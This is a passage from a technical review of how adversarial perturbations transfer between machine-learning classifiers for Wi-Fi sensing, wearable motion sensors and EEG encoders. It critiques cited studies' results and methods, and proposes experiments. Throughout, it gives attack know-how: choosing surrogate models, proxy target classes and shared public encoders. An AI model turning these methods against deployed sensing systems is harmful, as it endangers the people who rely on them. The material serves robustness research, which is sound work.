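The frequency operation mixes the perturbation in each frequency band with those in nearby bands, because a room affects similar frequencies in similar ways. One version weights bands at frequencies fᵢ and fⱼ by exp(−(2πτ|fᵢ − fⱼ|)²), where τ describes how far apart in time the echoes arrive. The time operation smooths the perturbation over time, since human movement alters the radio channel gradually. The antenna operation makes the perturbation's correlations between antennas match those in the clean signal. The budget operation then shrinks the perturbation if it is too large. A separate penalty discourages perturbations that make the data as a whole look unlike clean data.

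Smoothing limits the attacker much as the phone system's noise filter does. Suppose the attacker's changes to successive values alternate between +0.1 and −0.1. If smoothing replaces each change with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the changes cancel to zero, but a steady change of +0.1 passes through unchanged.

The table gives average success over perturbations 40, 20, 10 and 5 decibels weaker than the signal.

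| Dataset | White-box, unconstrained | White-box, constrained | Transfer, unconstrained | Transfer, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, laboratory | 53.5% | 27.1% | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| Activities, everyday settings | 75.4% | 19.3% | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Identity, laboratory | 8.2% | 7.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Identity, everyday settings | 2.2% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The constraints cut the already low transfer success between activity classifiers by about 60%. They had little effect on transfer between identity classifiers, where success was already near zero. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identity classifiers are inherently more resistant, but they used untargeted attacks on activity classifiers and targeted attacks on identity classifiers, so the difference could come largely from the attacker's goal. Running untargeted attacks on both tasks would settle this.

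The constraints only approximate what a transmitter could do. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes change the data after the receiver has processed it, and they list a comparison with real radio attacks as future work. The constrained rates are therefore more realistic than the unconstrained ones, but they don't measure success over the air.

One result casts doubt on the white-box figures. The benchmark's simplest design, a multilayer perceptron, mislabelled 4.2% of laboratory activities under direct white-box attack but 7.5% under attacks transferred from other networks. A white-box attacker can also use transferred examples, so the strongest white-box attack would succeed at least as often as the transferred ones, and the direct attack must have missed changes that would have worked. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes call this network the most robust on average, but on this dataset it may only have been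 harder to attack through its own gradients.

### Why the wearable and Wi-Fi rates differ

Untargeted transfer between algorithms succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on the UCI wearable data with the iterative method, compared with an average of 8.8% on laboratory Wi-Fi activities. The perturbation budget accounts for part of this gap. The Wi-Fi average includes perturbations of only 1% of the signal's size, and even the strongest Wi-Fi perturbation may have been smaller, relative to the input, than the one used on UCI.

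At the benchmark's strongest setting, 5 decibels, its transfer rates of 14.5% and 22.1% combine constrained and unconstrained attacks. If the constraints had the same relative effect at every budget, the unconstrained rates at 5 decibels would be about 21% and 33%. These estimates are fairer to compare with the wearable study, which imposed no physical constraints, but they are still well below its scores.

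The inputs probably affect transfer too. The wearable classifiers all received the same 45 statistics, so they all relied on the same preselected properties of the movement. The Wi-Fi networks received 85,500 numbers per laboratory sample and 14,000 per everyday sample, and networks of each design had to learn their own way of summarizing them. Sah and Ghasemzadeh could test this by attacking networks of different designs that take raw accelerometer readings.

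The wearable attack also took more steps than the Wi-Fi transfer attack, 50 compared with 30. It limited how much each feature could change, which encourages changes to every feature. The Wi-Fi transfer attack limited the total energy of the change, so it could concentrate on the inputs that mattered most to the source model. More steps might have improved transfer, as they did in the image tests of Suya and colleagues.

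Differences in scoring explain less of the gap. The Wi-Fi benchmark apparently counted only samples that the target had labelled correctly before the attack, since average success at 40 decibels was just 0.2% on a dataset where some networks made many mistakes without an attack. Scoring the wearable study the same way would lower the attack's success rate against UCI's support vector machine by at most five percentage points.

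Kim and colleagues' router-based attack transferred much better, reducing seven Wi-Fi classifiers to random guessing, but it used stronger perturbations than the benchmark did. Its success ratio is also calculated differently from the benchmark's score, because an altered recording that becomes correctly labelled counts against the attack. In the team's own dataset, most altered recordings were labelled "turn". The attack could therefore make a classifier repeat one mistake often, without giving the attacker the control that a targeted attack needs.

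Kim and colleagues also changed the surroundings between training and testing. When the source model was trained on recordings with a blocked path between transmitter and receiver and the target worked with a clear path, their attack removed 75% of the target's accuracy with a perturbation 3 decibels below the signal. A simpler imitation method needed a perturbation 3 decibels above the signal, about four times the power, to do the same. With these conditions reversed, two methods that reused precomputed perturbations needed them to be more than 5 decibels above the signal to reduce the target's accuracy to chance.

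### Newer tests on body movement

Transfer has also proved unreliable for classifiers that recognize actions from the positions of a person's joints. In *TASAR*, Diao, Wu and colleagues (2025) link this to their finding that the loss changes more sharply around the inputs of these classifiers than around those of image classifiers. A perturbation that produces a high loss on the source model may then produce a much lower loss on a slightly different target, just as the smallest perturbation in the three-number example narrowly missed the second model's boundary.

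Recent research on accelerometers and other inertial sensors has mostly turned to other attacks. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) concerns backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines a momentum-based method with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack to target particular sensors in multi-sensor systems. *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (2025), a survey of activity recognition with inertial sensors, describes strengthening these models against attacks as "still underexplored". Most of the direct evidence on transfer between algorithms and between people for inertial sensors therefore still comes from the 2020 wearable study.

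## Transfer between sensor positions and between datasets

Moving a sensor to another part of the body changes its signal much more than putting it on another person does. On MHEALTH, the networks that Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained labelled 67% and 81% of clean windows correctly when the people changed, but only 12% to 24% when the sensor position changed. Random guessing among the 11 activities would be correct 9% of the time. In an attack across positions, the target therefore misclassifies most windows even before they are perturbed.

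### Three pairs of positions

The table shows the highest scores for each pair over all attacks and budgets. The attacker's chosen label was "sitting".

| Source → target | Target's accuracy on clean source windows | Highest untargeted score | Highest targeted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest → left ankle | 18.75% | About 40% | Almost 0% |
| Right wrist → chest | 23.58% | Above 90% | About 80% |
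| Left ankle → right wrist | 19.89% | 98% | 0% |

If success meant any label other than the true one, an attacker could score 81% on the ankle model by sending it unaltered chest windows. The same method would score 76% on the chest model and 80% on the wrist model. The reported chest-to-ankle scores range from 0% to 40%. They can't be based on this rule, because even a score of 40% would mean that the ankle model labelled 60% of the attacked windows correctly, more than three times its rate on unaltered chest windows.

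If the scores instead count changed answers, as they seem to elsewhere in the study, the 98% score for ankle to wrist means the attack fooled the wrist model on at least 90% of the windows it had originally labelled correctly. For wrist to chest, where the score is 90%, the minimum is 58%. For chest to ankle, the minimum is zero, because every answer that changed could have been wrong before the attack. These minimums assume that the attacked windows were about as hard for the target model as the rest of the source data.

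The targeted results are difficult to interpret because the position tests used only one chosen label, "sitting". Suppose the chest model tends to label any badly distorted window "sitting". Wrist-to-chest attacks would then get high targeted and untargeted scores, even if the attacker had no control over the output. If the wrist model tends to label distorted windows "jogging", ankle-to-wrist attacks would get a high untargeted score and a targeted score of zero, as they did. Repeating the attacks with each of the 11 activities as the chosen label would test this explanation, since an attacker with control over the output should succeed with several of them.

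### Does distance on the body matter?

Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that adversarial examples transfer better between sensors that are near each other. They count the wrist and chest as near each other, and the ankle as far from both. The targeted scores are consistent with this conclusion, since only transfer from wrist to chest scored high, but the untargeted scores are not, because the highest was for transfer from ankle to wrist.

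Three tests can't show whether the distance between sensor positions affects transfer, because each position was the target only once. The results could instead reflect differences between the target networks. For example, the ankle network may be hard to disturb whatever the source. Testing all six directions, with several networks trained for each position, would separate these explanations. The chest-to-wrist test that Sah describes appears in neither version of the study.

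How similarly two body parts move may matter more for transfer than how far apart they are. When someone raises both arms in front of them, one of the MHEALTH exercises, the wrist travels a long way while the chest hardly moves. *Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking* (2025), a study of ordinary activity recognition, points out that a sensor on the upper body can barely detect pedalling on an exercise bike. In that study, adding left-leg recordings to right-arm training data significantly improved the classifier's accuracy on right-leg data, perhaps because the two legs make similar movements.

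That study used a dataset with sensors on the torso, the right arm and both legs, among other places. Attacks on the right-leg classifier from each of the other positions could show whether transfer depends on the distance between sensors or on how similarly they move. MHEALTH has no sensors on a matching pair of limbs, so it can't be used for this comparison.

### Transferring an example or a perturbation

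In the chest-to-ankle test, the ankle classifier receives an altered recording from the chest. Someone attacking a live ankle sensor would have to alter the ankle's own signal. Both are called "transfer", but the two attacks require different capabilities and can have different results.

Let f be the ankle classifier, x_c a chest window and x_a the ankle window recorded at the same moment. The attacker uses a chest model to compute a perturbation δ for x_c. Transferring the example means sending the whole altered chest window to the ankle classifier:

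f(x_c + δ)

Transferring the perturbation means adding the same change to the ankle's signal:

f(x_a + δ)

Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested only the transfer of examples, which requires an attacker who can replace the ankle sensor's whole window. Such an attacker could instead send an unaltered chest recording and get a wrong label about four times out of five, or replay an ankle recording of the desired activity.

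An adversarial example can transfer to a model for another sensor position even if its perturbation fails when added to that sensor's own reading. Suppose the chest model computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and the ankle model computes 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃, with positive scores meaning "walking". For the chest reading (0.2, 0.1, −0.2), the attacker computes the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). This lowers the ankle model's score for the chest reading from 0.15 to −0.10, so the example transfers. But the ankle moves more than the chest, and the ankle sensor reads (0.6, 0.2, 0.1), which scores 0.85. Adding the perturbation to this reading lowers the score only to 0.60, so the label is still "walking".

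In these linear models, a perturbation always changes the score by the same amount. In a neural network, its effect also depends on the window it is added to, so a perturbation made for a chest window may move an ankle window's score in the wrong direction for the attacker. *Beyond Boundaries* (2023), a survey of transferable attacks, distinguishes transfer between inputs, between domains and between models, and moving a perturbation from chest to ankle involves all three.

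MHEALTH is well suited to testing this because its three sensors recorded simultaneously. An experiment could run as follows:

1. Train the chest and ankle models on different volunteers, so that the attacker doesn't have recordings of the target's own training sessions.
2. Compute a perturbation for a chest window and convert it to metres per second squared.
3. Convert it to the ankle model's scale and add it to the ankle window from the same moment.
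4. Count how often the label becomes wrong, using only windows that the ankle model labelled correctly before the attack.
5. Repeat with random noise of the same size, and with perturbations computed for other chest windows.

The ankle model labels 97% of ankle windows correctly, so step 4 would discard few of them. The same rule would discard four fifths of the chest windows in the original test. Step 5 would also show whether the attacker needs the victim's chest readings. If perturbations made for other windows worked equally well, the attacker could prepare one in advance. Otherwise the attacker would need a second sensor on the victim's chest, or a way to estimate its readings, as Kurniawan and colleagues did for the sensors their attacker couldn't see.

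An attacker who can read the ankle signal could also run the ankle window through the chest model and compute the perturbation there. However, the chest model labels only 12% of ankle windows correctly, so its gradients may be a poor guide. The sensor axis that points up on the chest may point sideways on the ankle, so the attacker might also have to rotate the perturbation to match.

### Three pairs of datasets

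The tests between datasets also transfer adversarial examples, so the target model receives altered windows from the source dataset. The table shows scores at each perturbation budget for untargeted versions of two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the momentum iterative method.

| Source → target | Attack | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI → MHEALTH | Fast gradient | 0.11% | 0.85% | 11.96% | 36.15% |
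| UCI → MHEALTH | Momentum | 0.19% | 0.97% | 13.09% | 40.23% |
| Daily Log → UCI | Fast gradient | 11.80% | 27.88% | 51.20% | 82.52% |
| Daily Log → UCI | Momentum | 8.51% | 20.32% | 41.32% | 74.73% |
| MHEALTH → Daily Log | Fast gradient | 24.35% | 30.84% | 30.60% | 31.25% |
| MHEALTH → Daily Log | Momentum | 25.56% | 32.37% | 35.25% | 39.98% |

The pair that looks most vulnerable depends on the budget. At 0.1, attacks from MHEALTH to Daily Log were the most successful, but at 0.9 they were much less successful than those from Daily Log to UCI. Sah and Ghasemzadeh describe the MHEALTH-to-Daily-Log results as very similar to those from UCI to MHEALTH, and the highest scores are almost the same, at 39.98% and 40.23%. But at the smallest budget, the fast gradient sign method changed about a quarter of the Daily Log model's predictions and only about one in a thousand of the MHEALTH model's.

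The Carlini-Wagner attack shows a similar contrast, altering more than 12% of the Daily Log model's predictions but only 0.03% of the MHEALTH model's. The Daily Log model may have given several activities similar scores for many of the unfamiliar windows, while the MHEALTH model may have assigned them to one activity with high confidence, correctly or not. The models' predictions on clean windows would show whether this happened.

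One attack scored 82.52% between datasets, although the study concludes that such transfer was very low throughout. In the dataset tests, the Daily Log model was the easiest of the three to disturb with a small fast-gradient or momentum perturbation. The study nevertheless describes targets trained on Daily Log as more robust and recommends training on large, real-world datasets.

No targeted attack from UCI to MHEALTH or from MHEALTH to Daily Log succeeded. From Daily Log to UCI, the highest targeted success rate was 11.70%, for the basic iterative method at the smallest perturbation budget. As the budget rose to 0.9, this method's success rate rose from 52% to 97% on the source model but fell to 4% on the target model. The larger perturbations seem to have depended on details of the source model that the target model didn't share.

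At a budget of 0.1, targeted examples from the fast gradient sign method fooled the source model 0.43% of the time and the target model 11.51% of the time. With so few successes on the source, transfer can hardly explain the higher rate on the target. Clean windows that the UCI model already labelled "sitting" can't account for most of the successes either, because targeted Carlini-Wagner examples, which probably differ little from clean windows, succeeded only about 1.4% of the time. The UCI model may instead label some windows "sitting" after almost any disturbance of this size, which a test with random noise could check.

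Swapping source and target changes nearly everything in the test, including the windows, the gradients and the available labels, so direction matters. The three tests run from UCI to MHEALTH, from MHEALTH to Daily Log, and from Daily Log to UCI, so no pair is tested in both directions. The 82.52% from Daily Log to UCI therefore does not show how well an attack from UCI to Daily Log would work. Each dataset is again the target only once, so the 82.52% may just reflect UCI being an easy target.

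The sensor position probably also changes between datasets, although Sah and Ghasemzadeh don't specify which of MHEALTH's three sensors they used in these tests.

The recording device also changes between datasets. *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* lists sampling rate, sensitivity and noise among the differences between devices that make recognition harder. The position tests used three sensors of the same type, and the dataset tests changed the device along with everything else, so neither measured the effect of the device alone. Recording the same people with two brands of sensor strapped together would isolate that effect.

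### Labels that only one system has

Two manufacturers may train their trackers to recognize different activities. The UCI dataset has six labels, including walking downstairs. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, MHEALTH has no label for walking downstairs but has labels for cycling, jogging, running, crouching, bending at the waist and raising the arms, none of which are in the UCI dataset.

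The MHEALTH model has no correct label for a UCI window of someone walking downstairs. If success means any label other than the true one, every such window counts as a success before the attack begins. If success means a changed label, an attack that turns "walking" into "climbing stairs" succeeds, although it is debatable which label is closer to the truth. If the test includes only windows that the model labels correctly before the attack, it excludes this activity entirely.

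The label mismatch depends on the direction of transfer. Only one of UCI's six activities has no counterpart among the 11 that the study used from MHEALTH, but six of those 11 have no counterpart in UCI. If MHEALTH examples were tested on a model trained on UCI, more than half the activities would have no correct label. Researchers could report results for the shared activities separately, and merge labels such as walking upstairs and downstairs where one dataset doesn't distinguish them.

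In a targeted attack, an attacker with a UCI model can't directly compute a perturbation towards "cycling", because that model has no output for cycling. The wearable tests avoid this problem by using "sitting" as the target class.

*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on image classifiers that works even when the source model lacks the class the attacker wants the target to predict. The attacker sends clean images from each source class to the target and records the labels it returns. If the target often labels lizards "snake", the attacker uses "lizard" as a proxy for "snake" and computes a perturbation towards "lizard" on the source model. This requires a small number of queries, but the target needs to return only labels.

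The source and target models were trained on separate sets of 15 image classes. The table shows the average success of two targeted attacks on six target models. One attack pushes the source model's output towards the proxy class, and the other makes the image's internal representation in the source model resemble that class.

| Desired label | Proxy class | Output attack | Representation attack |
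|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

All five proxies had looked promising based on the target's answers, so a strong match between classes was not enough for success, which also depended on the original image. When the desired label was "snake", the representation attack succeeded on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images. Inkawhich and colleagues started with images from the target's own classes that the target had labelled correctly, so they tested whether perturbations transfer, not whether complete examples from the source's data do.

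An attacker could try the same method on a wearable. If an MHEALTH model labelled many UCI windows of walking upstairs "jogging", the attacker could use "walking upstairs" as a proxy for "jogging". The gap between the two image attacks also suggests that low targeted scores for wearables may be partly due to the attack method. All the gradient attacks in the wearable study aimed at the model's output, and none was designed to imitate the model's internal representation of the chosen activity.

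### Models built on a shared encoder

Developers may no longer train systems for different positions or datasets separately. They can start from a foundation model, which has learned general patterns from a very large collection of recordings, and adapt it to a particular product. *Inertia-1* (2026) is an open study of such models for wearables, using more than 18.2 million hours of accelerometer data. *EdgeHAR* (2026) trains a compact model on three datasets and adapts it to a fourth using 2% of the new dataset's samples. The model recognizes activities from unseen sensor positions more accurately than earlier methods, but the tests did not measure its resistance to attacks.

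Sharing an encoder, the part of the model that turns a signal into an internal representation, could help an attacker. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this on EEG. The attacker can download the public encoder but can't see or query the private model a developer has built from it. The attacker also has a few labelled recordings of the same task.

The attacker passes these recordings through the encoder and averages the results for each class to get a prototype, p_c. A new recording x then gets a score for each class c:

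s_c(x) = cos(z(x), p_c)

z(x) is the encoder's representation of x, rescaled so that the directions in which recordings of the same class vary most don't dominate. The cosine is highest when z(x) and the prototype point the same way. The attacker treats these cosine scores as a classifier's output and takes one fast-gradient step, with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations, to make the true class less likely.

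In one experiment, the private models classified four imagined movements by people they hadn't been trained on. The attacker's labelled recordings came either from other people in the same dataset or from a single person in another dataset, recorded with different equipment. The table gives balanced accuracy, which would be 25% for guessing.

| Encoder | What the developer trained | Clean | Attack, same dataset | Attack, other dataset |
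|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | New last layer only | 48.0% | 23.6% | 33.1% |
| LaBraM | Whole model | 52.3% | 37.0% | 43.8% |
| Neuro-GPT | New last layer only | 41.2% | 15.6% | 20.9% |
| Neuro-GPT | Whole model | 54.9% | 38.6% | 37.5% |
| CBraMod | New last layer only | 45.4% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| CBraMod | Whole model | 53.7% | 46.8% | 47.0% |

Attacks using recordings from the other dataset cut accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on average, compared with 20.1 for recordings from the same dataset. Changing datasets probably weakens the attack by more than this 3.4-point difference, because the attacker had 74 recordings per class from the other dataset and only 20 from the same one. With 100 per class from the same dataset, the average drop was 30.3 points. Random noise changed accuracy by less than half a point.

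Unlike the wearable tests, this experiment adds the perturbation to the target's own signal. It is therefore better evidence that an attacker could use another dataset to disturb a system in use, though the attacker still needs digital access to the recording and has to know which movement the person is imagining. Training the whole model roughly halved the damage. All the targets started from the attacker's encoder, so the results don't show how well the attack would transfer between independently trained systems.

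Cong and colleagues also require the attacker's recordings to have the same labels as the target. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) proposes a threat model without this requirement, in which the attacker has a public encoder but no access to the tasks that developers later use the encoder for. An attack still succeeds only if it produces the intended label.

None of this research tests the risk from shared encoders for motion sensors. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) attacks six foundation models directly, but those models forecast future values and don't classify activities. In *Sensor Privacy as a Spectrum*, Paul, Bovero and colleagues (2026) found that inferring people's activities from detailed motion data depended heavily on the device and its placement, and worked less well across sensors and datasets. That might limit attacks between separately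 trained trackers, but two trackers adapted from one public encoder would have much more in common. Researchers could test the risk by adapting an open encoder to wrist data and to ankle data, then adding perturbations computed with the wrist model to ankle signals.

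## Does similarity between source and target predict transfer?

Threat models usually rank attackers by how closely their source system resembles the target. An attacker with the target's own training data ranks above one with recordings of other people, who ranks above one with a different dataset. Sah and Ghasemzadeh support this ranking with an argument about shared features, which has four steps:

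1. Models trained on similar data learn similar brittle features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change can reverse.
2. Adversarial examples work by changing these features.
3. Attacks therefore transfer more often between models that share more of them.
4. The target's accuracy on clean source data indicates how many they share.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh advise manufacturers to train on private data, or else to alter public data, for example by adding noise, so that it differs from an attacker's copy. If such differences do not reduce transfer, private data may protect a product less than its maker expects.

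### Where the idea of brittle features comes from

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed the first two steps to explain the errors of image classifiers. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

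It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust, or brittle. Suppose the label +1 means walking and −1 means sitting. The overall spread of the readings is probably robust, because an attacker would have to make large changes to many readings to make walking look like sitting. A faint rattle from a loose belt clip could be brittle. If the rattle occurs with every step in the training recordings, a model may rely on it, but an attacker can cancel it with a tiny change.

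Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features. They slightly altered photographs from ten classes so that a standard network misclassified each one, then labelled each photograph with the wrong class the network had chosen. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. When all photographs from the same true class received the same wrong label, new networks trained on the collection still classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. Guessing would score 10%, and relying on what people see in the pictures would score even less. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

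They also trained five network designs on the mislabelled photographs. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. This supports the third step, though with only five designs. It also suggests that network design affects which brittle features a model picks up, even from identical training data.

The theory leaves room for other causes. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't exploit brittle features. Those examples didn't transfer, which fits the third step but means the second holds for only some attacks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that brittle features depend on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, so the two kinds may be hard to separate. All these experiments used images. Researchers could repeat the relabelling test on accelerometer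 windows and see whether a network trained on mislabelled wrist data can classify clean chest data.

### Clean accuracy as a measure of overlap

For the fourth step, Sah and Ghasemzadeh compared the target's accuracy on clean source windows with the success of the targeted iterative attack and concluded that the two were directly proportional. Their other results don't follow this pattern.

| Test | Target's accuracy on clean source windows | Targeted success |
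|---|---|---|
| Between algorithms, UCI (five targets) | 73–85% | 25–42% |
| Between algorithms, Daily Log (five targets) | 85–90% | 0.1–6% |
| Across people, MHEALTH | 81% | Low at every budget |
| Right wrist to chest | 24% | Up to about 80% |
| Left ankle to right wrist | 20% | 0% |

The first two rows show the iterative attack at a budget of 0.5, and the last two show the best result for any attack and budget. All five classifiers were more accurate on Daily Log than on UCI, yet both the targeted and untargeted iterative attacks did worse against each of them on Daily Log. The wrist-to-chest transfer is just as hard to reconcile with proportionality, because the target labelled only a quarter of the clean windows correctly.

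These results are evidence against using clean accuracy to measure overlap, but not necessarily against the idea that shared features help attacks transfer. Accuracy combines the effects of robust and brittle features. Two models may also react to the same brittle feature but associate it with different activities. For example, a wrist model might associate a vibration with "climbing stairs" while a chest model associates it with "jogging". The chest model would then mislabel clean wrist windows, but an attack that alters that vibration could still change its output.

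Sah and Ghasemzadeh also drew two-dimensional maps of adversarial examples and clean windows, placing similar windows close together. The two groups overlapped most where attacks transferred well. However, the maps showed the successful examples that the target had most confidently assigned to the chosen class, but a random selection of the failed ones. This selection would tend to produce more overlap for successful attacks, whatever made them succeed.

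### Weak transfer despite shared data

By contrast, attacks rarely transferred in the Wi-Fi benchmark of Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, even though the source and target networks were trained on the same dataset. Success rates also varied widely, with standard deviations of 10.5 and 17.1 percentage points on the two activity datasets under the strongest perturbations, about three quarters of the averages. Some of this spread probably comes from combining attacks with and without physical constraints. But the most vulnerable network design also changed with the dataset and task, so knowing that two models share training data does little to predict whether attacks will transfer between them.

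This is compatible with the shared-features argument if different designs learn different brittle features from the same data. In that case, though, a threat model can't use shared data as a proxy for shared features.

### Other explanations for the wrist-to-chest result

"Sitting" may be the chest model's default class, the label it gives to almost any badly distorted window. If so, the attack would succeed even if the two models shared no features. In the MHEALTH test across people, where targeted attacks mostly failed, the chosen label was "walking", according to the study's appendix. The different labels could therefore explain why the two tests had different results.

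Another hypothesis is that the chest model is unusually sensitive, so many kinds of change alter its output. A third is that the wrist and chest models respond to similar changes, even though they label clean windows differently. The existing results can't distinguish between these hypotheses, but measurements on the models could.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues give a more exact account of transfer, based on the target's loss after the attack. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the clean input and ĝ the gradient of the source's loss there. An attacker with a budget of ε in Euclidean distance moves the input by εĝ/‖ĝ‖, the direction that raises the source's loss fastest. For a small change, the target's loss rises by about

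Δℓ ≈ ε · (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε · S · R

S = ‖g‖ is the size of the target's gradient, or how sensitive the target is to small changes. R is the alignment of the two gradients, the cosine of the angle between them:

R = (ĝ · g)/(‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

If R is 1, an attack built on the source works as well as one built on the target. If R is 0, the attack has almost no effect, and if R is negative, the attack lowers the target's loss.

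For a two-input classifier with a target gradient of (3, 4), S = 5. If the source gradient is (4, 3), which also has length 5, an attacker with ε = 0.1 changes the input by 0.1 × (4, 3)/5 = (0.08, 0.06). This raises the target's loss by 0.08 × 3 + 0.06 × 4 = 0.48. An attacker who knew the target's gradient could raise the loss by 0.5.

| Source gradient | Target gradient | Alignment R | Size S | Rise in target's loss |
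|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 5 | 0.48 |
| (−3, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.28 | 5 | 0.14 |
| (4, −3) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.048 |

The poorly aligned source in the second row does about three times as much damage as the well-aligned source in the last row because its target is ten times as sensitive, so ranking the two attacks by similarity alone would put them in the wrong order.

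Most of the wearable attacks limited how much each number could change, rather than the Euclidean distance. For a single fast-gradient step, the rise is then ε · Σ sign(ĝᵢ)gᵢ, which depends only on whether the two gradients' signs match and on the size of the target's gradient. In the first row, both signs match, so the attacker gets the largest possible rise, 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, even though the gradients point in slightly different directions.

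The third measure, V, is how much the source's loss at a given point varies when the attacker retrains the source model on different samples from the same distribution:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

Here ℓ̂ is the source's loss, and E averages over the training samples. If V is large, the source's loss at the point an attack finds may be high only because of one particular training run, and the target's loss there may not be high.

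Transfer often works better in one direction than the other, as it did between the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues. S and V can also explain this difference, because each describes only one of the two models. R can't, because its value at a given input is the same whichever model is the source.

### What Demontis and colleagues measured

In their main evasion experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They made simpler and more complex versions of each, mostly by varying regularization, a penalty that discourages complexity. They trained the source and target on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker made no queries.

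When a source model's gradients aligned better with the target's, its perturbations were more like those computed on the target, and they caused damage closer to that of a white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. Among gradient-based classifiers of the same kind, simpler targets had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. Simpler sources had less variable losses and generally transferred better. They worked nearly as well when trained on a fifth of the source images, so an attacker with little data may be almost as dangerous as one with a lot.

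A second experiment, on Android malware, confirmed the main findings but gave a different result for random forests. On the digits, small perturbations computed on most other models easily fooled the forests. One tree tested whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack flipped the result by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On malware, where the attack could change only a few features, the forests were much more robust. The wearable study's decision tree may have had a weakness similar to that of the digit forests, since tiny perturbations changed many of its predictions. In such cases, an attack can succeed because the target is fragile, even if the source resembles it very little.

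The experiments are a limited guide to sensors. They used two classes and always drew source and target data from the same distribution, so they didn't test a change of people or sensor position. The formula assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the whole perturbation, which is doubtful for neural networks at the wearable study's larger budgets. S and V can be compared fairly only between models of the same kind.

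An attacker can't measure alignment directly without the target's gradients, but researchers with both the wrist and chest models could. They would compute R between the two models on wrist windows, at the clean inputs and at several steps of the attack. High alignment would support the shared-features explanation. If alignment were near zero and the attack still succeeded, distortion would be more likely.

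### The most similar source may not be the best

Copying the target's training procedure exactly can be a poor choice, even for an attacker who knows it. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved image classifiers after each pass through the training data and ran attacks between different stages of two separately trained networks of the same design. Sources from about the 20th to the 40th pass did better than later ones against almost every stage of the target, so matching the target's stage didn't give the best transfer.

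With the momentum method, the best source from early in training reduced a fully trained target of the same design to 2.23% accuracy, while a fully trained source reduced it to 15.63%. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the difference to smoother loss functions, which fits the results of Demontis and colleagues. The early source's advantage was smaller on a larger image dataset and disappeared for some pairs of networks. On the smaller dataset, the same training stage worked best against all targets under most attacks, so an attacker could find it by testing their own models, without querying the target.

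In *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) trained a source model specifically to produce transferable attacks. During training, they attacked this model, tested the results on several other models, and adjusted its weights to increase those models' losses. Their attacker has the target's dataset but can't query the target. Attacks from the trained model fooled model designs not used in its training much more often than earlier methods did, so two attackers with the same data and access can differ greatly in strength.

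The effect of making the source robust is less clear. Awad and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which learn from adversarial examples as a defence. Lower accuracy in the table means stronger transfer.

| Source | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

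Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different models rely on the same broad, meaningful features. The right-hand column fits this explanation, since attacks worked best when both models had the same kind of training. But the robust source also did better against ordinary targets, which it resembled less. Attacks also transferred well between closely related designs, but Awad and colleagues warn that an attacker who doesn't know the target can't count on finding a closely related model.

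*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no such benefit from robustness. It compared ten defended sources that differed in robustness and reported correlations between robustness and transfer ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten sources, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the test might have missed a moderate effect. The two findings can also both be true if having a defence matters more than how strong it is.

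Attackers can also use several source models. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) found that attacks generally transferred better from a more diverse set of source models than from a set of similar ones. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) builds such a set by repeatedly adding the model whose gradients align least with those of the models already chosen. This requires no access to the target, because the attacker compares only their own models.

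### Estimating the risk before release

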